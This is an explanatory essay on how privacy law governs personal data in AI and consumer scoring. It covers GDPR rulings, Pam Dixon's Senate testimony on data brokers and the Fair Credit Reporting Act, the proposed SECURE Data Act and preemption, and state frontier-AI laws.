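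Europe is the best test of whether a general data protection law can govern the use of personal data in AI, because the GDPR has no blanket exemption for public data. In 2022, regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs to build a facial recognition system, €20 million. The Dutch regulator went further and advised that scraping personal data almost always violates the GDPR. One reason it gave was that making money is not in itself a "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing data without consent. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that narrow reading in October 2024, when it held that a commercial interest can qualify.

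In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data used in training, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. Developers can rely on legitimate interest if they have a lawful and clearly defined purpose, need the data for it, and do not override people's rights. Unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful, unless the model is anonymous.

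The opinion is good evidence for Dixon's general approach, because regulators extended an existing law to model training without waiting for a new one. It is weaker evidence for her American version, since the Privacy Act does not apply to companies in general and OMB is not an independent regulator that can fine an agency.

The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would confirm that legitimate interest can cover the development and operation of AI, with safeguards and a right to object. It would also treat data as personal only for an organisation that has means reasonably likely to identify the person. Both changes needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Court of Justice had already moved towards this "relative" view of personal data. Daniel Vilardell and Sunoo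 Park criticised that view as contrary to the GDPR's goals in a paper at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference.

The first change would give developers more certainty and keep AI training under data protection law. The second would put some data outside that law. A company could remove the names from its files and pass the files to a buyer who had no realistic way of restoring the names. The buyer might then hold no personal data under that law, even if it used the files to decide how to treat whole classes of people. Dixon described almost the same gap in American law to OMB in 2024.

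## Gaps in US federal privacy law

Dixon's approach is easier to apply to federal agencies than to companies. An agency that buys a fraud model must usually publish a system of records notice (SORN) and a privacy impact assessment (PIA), and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can order it to mention the model in both. A data broker that builds the same model has to publish neither, and OMB has no power over it. No general federal law fills that gap, as Alicia Puente Cackley of the Government Accountability Office told a Senate hearing in June 2019 (Senate Banking Committee, *Data Brokers and the Impact on Financial Data Privacy*, 2021).

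Dixon was the only other witness. She asked the senators to expand the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which does bind companies, and drew on research she and Gellman had published five years earlier.

### Secret consumer scores

*The Scoring of America* (2014) surveyed consumer scores, which are numbers that companies compute from data about a person or household to predict behaviour or value. Dixon told the Senate that she and Gellman had identified hundreds of types. The Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014) listed several. A job security score was said to predict a person's future income and ability to pay. "Churn" scores predicted when a customer would move to another bank or phone company. A health risk score estimated the cost of an insured person's care, which Dixon called a proxy for how sick the person was.

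The main finding was that people could not see these scores. They did not know which facts had gone into a score or who had bought it, so they had no way to correct a mistake. Dixon compared them to borrowers in the 1950s, before Congress regulated credit reports. She and Gellman recommended that no scores or factors be secret, and that people be able to see their scores and ask for corrections.

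The Direct Marketing Association, which represented the industry, thought the worry was misplaced. Its spokeswoman told The Spokesman-Review that the worst result of a wrong prediction in marketing is an offer the consumer doesn't want. That is a fair answer for garden furniture ads but a much weaker one for loans, because a person who sees only expensive offers may accept one. Cackley told the senators that unseen scores can affect which products companies offer people and at what price.

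### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers

The Act regulates consumer reports, which are roughly information about a person that a credit bureau or similar company supplies to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something comparable. A bureau may supply a report only for purposes the Act lists. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days.

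The Act also limits marketing. A lender may use credit files to choose whom to approach, but it must make those people a firm offer of credit, and anyone can opt out of having their file used this way.

These protections apply to information about an individual, and mainly to decisions about eligibility. Sellers of neighbourhood scores rely on both limits. They average the credit data of everyone who lives in a ZIP+4 area, a postal code that often covers one side of a city block. In written answers to the committee, Dixon named such products from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three national credit bureaus.

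Suppose ten adults live in such an area. Eight have a credit score of 600 and two, including Maria, have 780, so the average is 636. A lender buys the average score and advertises a 15 percent loan to areas above 700 and a 36 percent loan to areas below 660. Maria sees only the ad for the 36 percent loan. If she borrows $5,000 and repays it after a year, she pays $1,800 in interest instead of $750, although her own record would probably have qualified her for the 15 percent loan.

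| What the lender does | Does the Act apply? | What Maria learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses her application because of her own score | Yes | That a credit report counted against her, and how to dispute it |
| Uses her own credit file to choose whom to approach | Yes, so it must make a firm offer | That the offer is based on her credit file, and how to opt out |
| Uses the average of 636 to choose her advertisement | Sellers treat this as outside the Act | Nothing |
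| Uses the average of 636 to refuse her application | Probably, but the Act does not mention such scores | Nothing, unless the lender accepts that the Act applies |

Dixon was not entirely consistent about whether the Act covers household scores. At the hearing she said it does not. In her written answers she called this a loophole, but also said that a company that applies such a score to an individual's application is already violating the Act. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in a 2016 report on big data, saying it would probably treat an analysis of a group as a consumer report if the supplier knew that a lender would use it to decide about a particular applicant. The clearest gap is therefore in marketing, while for applications the problem is mostly detecting violations.

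Dixon's evidence of misuse came largely from sales material. One seller recommended adding neighbourhood scores to a customer database to find creditworthy people, or subprime ones for "special finance offers". Another advertised scores that aligned closely with real credit scores and needed no preapproval. This material is good evidence of how companies sold the scores, but it doesn't show how often lenders used them to judge applicants. The GAO told the committee it had not studied the question.

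Extending the Act to neighbourhood scores would help Maria mainly by limiting the purposes for which companies could use them. Dixon wrote that if the Act clearly covered aggregate credit scores, companies could no longer use them for general marketing. The lender would have to make Maria a firm offer based on a credit file or advertise without the score. The right to correct errors would help her less, because the average of 636 is accurate.

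### Dixon before the Senate

Dixon told the senators that "very small changes" to the Act would make a meaningful difference. Her written answers set out a longer programme for data brokers. She wanted Congress to:

- forbid them to use data for fraud or discrimination;
- require them to let people opt out;
- make the opt-out uniform in form and content;
- create a single registry of brokers;
- widen the Act's definition of eligibility to cover household scores and other scores that matter in people's lives;
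- make brokers notify people of data breaches;
- require them to maintain security standards and show improvement.

The opt-out is in some tension with what she had said at the hearing. When Senator Jack Reed proposed a prominent opt-out on websites, Dixon doubted that opting out was possible because data now moves through so many companies. She said that even if brokers collected nothing more, they could create new data about people by prediction. She preferred to restrict harmful uses. In her written answers, she defended the opt-out only as one measure among several. She reported that people who tried to opt out of just the larger brokers needed about 40 hours.

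Senators from both parties were sympathetic. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat, complained that no data broker had agreed to testify. He asked any industry representatives in the room to raise their hands, and nobody did. Tim Scott, a Republican, compared the scores to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Dixon's example of such a score was the new "adversity score" that the College Board, which runs the SAT, supplied to universities but did not show to students. The College Board dropped that single score two months later.

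Senator Brian Schatz made the most serious objection, that the Act does not work well even for credit bureaus because it leaves consumers to find and fix the bureaus' mistakes. Senator Kyrsten Sinema cited a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had an error in at least one credit report. Dixon agreed that the Act had "cracks and fissures", but said it had at least ended secrecy. Schatz suggested adding a duty of care that companies would owe to anyone whose data they held, and a power for regulators to run a company's algorithm repeatedly to see whether it worked as a proxy for race. Such testing would help in Maria's case more than a right of access, since discrimination by neighbourhood shows up only when someone compares results across many people.

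Senator John Kennedy wanted a law giving people ownership of their data and the right to license it. Dixon replied that she saw data as a common resource that several parties could claim, and that a meaningful licence would require enormous disclosures. Kennedy complained that experts never offer a solution. His impatience was understandable, but a licence would not have helped Maria, because the score that affected her came mostly from her neighbours' data, which she could neither own nor withhold.

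Cackley and Dixon disagreed most clearly over a general privacy law. Cackley said the sectoral approach left too many gaps and favoured a comprehensive framework, possibly combined with the existing laws. Dixon asked whether the sectoral system might be "a feature, not a bug", because each law came from careful work on a narrow problem. She worried that "massive preemption", in which federal law displaces state law, would be disruptive. She wanted Congress to apply the Fair Information Practices to the gaps and leave the existing laws in place.

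Dixon thought standards could fill many of these gaps. With the law professor Jane Winn, she had proposed a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission could recognise privacy standards written through an open and balanced process. She noted that the Food and Drug Administration already recognises more than 1,000 standards for medical devices. She distinguished this kind of standard-setting from self-regulation, which she said had "utterly failed" among data brokers. The distinction is sound, but a voluntary process still needs the industry to take part, and the brokers had just declined to attend a hearing.

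In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to close part of the gap without Congress by proposing a rule that would have brought many data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

### An independent body for federal privacy

In March 2024 Dixon also told OMB that federal privacy activities need an independent reviewing body. The World Privacy Forum had searched a year of the Federal Register and found 487 documents that mentioned the Privacy Act. It tries to review such notices but cannot read them all.

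An independent body could have the job of reading the notices, and agencies would find it harder to ignore than a small charity. But it would have no authority over data brokers unless Congress also gave it powers over companies, as European countries have done with their regulators.

### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced a general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), in April 2026. It includes consumer rights, limits on data collection, a data broker registry and enforcement rules, and it would preempt state privacy laws. Its backers called it a commonsense extension of the nearly two dozen state laws already in place, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

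Most of those states follow a model that Virginia adopted in 2021. People can see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, targeted advertising and some automated profiling. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue. Under the model's data minimisation rule, a company may collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can collect more by disclosing broader purposes. Maryland's stricter rule ties collection to the product or service the customer asked for.

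The case for a single federal standard is strongest in the states that have no privacy law. Supporters at a House hearing in June counted 22 states with privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Residents of the other 28 states would gain general rights over their data for the first time. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance argued that companies should handle people's data responsibly wherever those people live. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses struggle with differing state requirements. A small firm that sells online can't easily track 22 sets of rules, while a large one can hire lawyers to do it.

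Opponents object mainly to the bill's ceiling on state law. EPIC, whose deputy director testified at the hearing, and California's privacy agency argue that the bill would set weak rules, remove existing rights and stop states from restoring them. Hawaii's consumer protection office added that a ceiling would limit the state legislature's ability to respond to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). Consent was also disputed at the hearing, where supporters presented the bill as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

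A federal ceiling could displace two protections in California law. The state's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, which is close to the unified opt-out that Dixon wanted in 2019. California also defines personal information to include data about a household. The Virginia model covers only data that can be linked to an identifiable individual, so it might not cover a score for a household or a block. If the federal bill followed Virginia on this point and displaced California's law, it could preserve the gap that Dixon described to the Senate and extend it to California, which has partly closed it.

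Congress could instead set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force, as HIPAA does for medical records. This would give people in the 28 states new rights without taking any from Californians. But it would not give businesses the uniformity they want, so they might have little reason to support the bill. The evidence so far favors the opponents' argument about people who would lose protection and the supporters' argument about people who have none.

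Dixon does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill or filed comments with the House privacy working group that sought views in 2025. Her 2019 concern about preemption is relevant, but she was discussing general legislation seven years before the bill and also asked for a broker registry and uniform rules, so her remarks do not establish whether she supports or opposes it.

It is unclear whether the bill advanced after the June hearing. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will control the committees in the next Congress. They are likely to prefer stronger rights and more freedom for states to set their own rules, but their control will not settle the argument over preemption. In 2022 a bipartisan privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 votes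 to 2 but never reached the floor, partly because the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi of California, objected that it would weaken her state's protections. President Trump could also veto a new bill.

In *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. Congress was also considering a major rewrite of financial privacy law that would give consumers stronger rights over their financial data, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026). A law for one sector is closer in form to what Dixon asked for in 2019.

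### AI laws that do not depend on personal data

States have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as the trade site The Paypers reported in November 2026.

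These duties apply whether or not a model processes personal data. A model could help someone design a biological weapon without revealing any personal information, so even a perfect privacy law would not address that danger. Dixon had allowed for such cases in the World Privacy Forum's 2023 filing.

The two states also show that lawmakers can regulate advanced AI with or without a general privacy law. California had a strong privacy law with its own enforcement agency, but still needed SB 53 to address catastrophic risks. New York had no comprehensive consumer privacy law when it enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. The lack of a federal privacy law therefore does not prevent governments from addressing such risks.

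It is a much greater barrier in cases like Maria's. Her lender used an average of ten numbers, which hardly counts as AI, and the company that computed it was not a frontier developer, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would protect her. The same is true of most consumer scores, including those companies now produce with machine learning.

The frontier laws share a weakness with PIAs, because they rely heavily on documents that the regulated organisation writes about itself. Illinois, however, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

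A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would also let the federal government override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. If Congress adopted both this proposal and the SECURE Data Act, states would lose much of their power to fill gaps in privacy and AI law, and people's protection would depend on how well Congress had written the federal rules.
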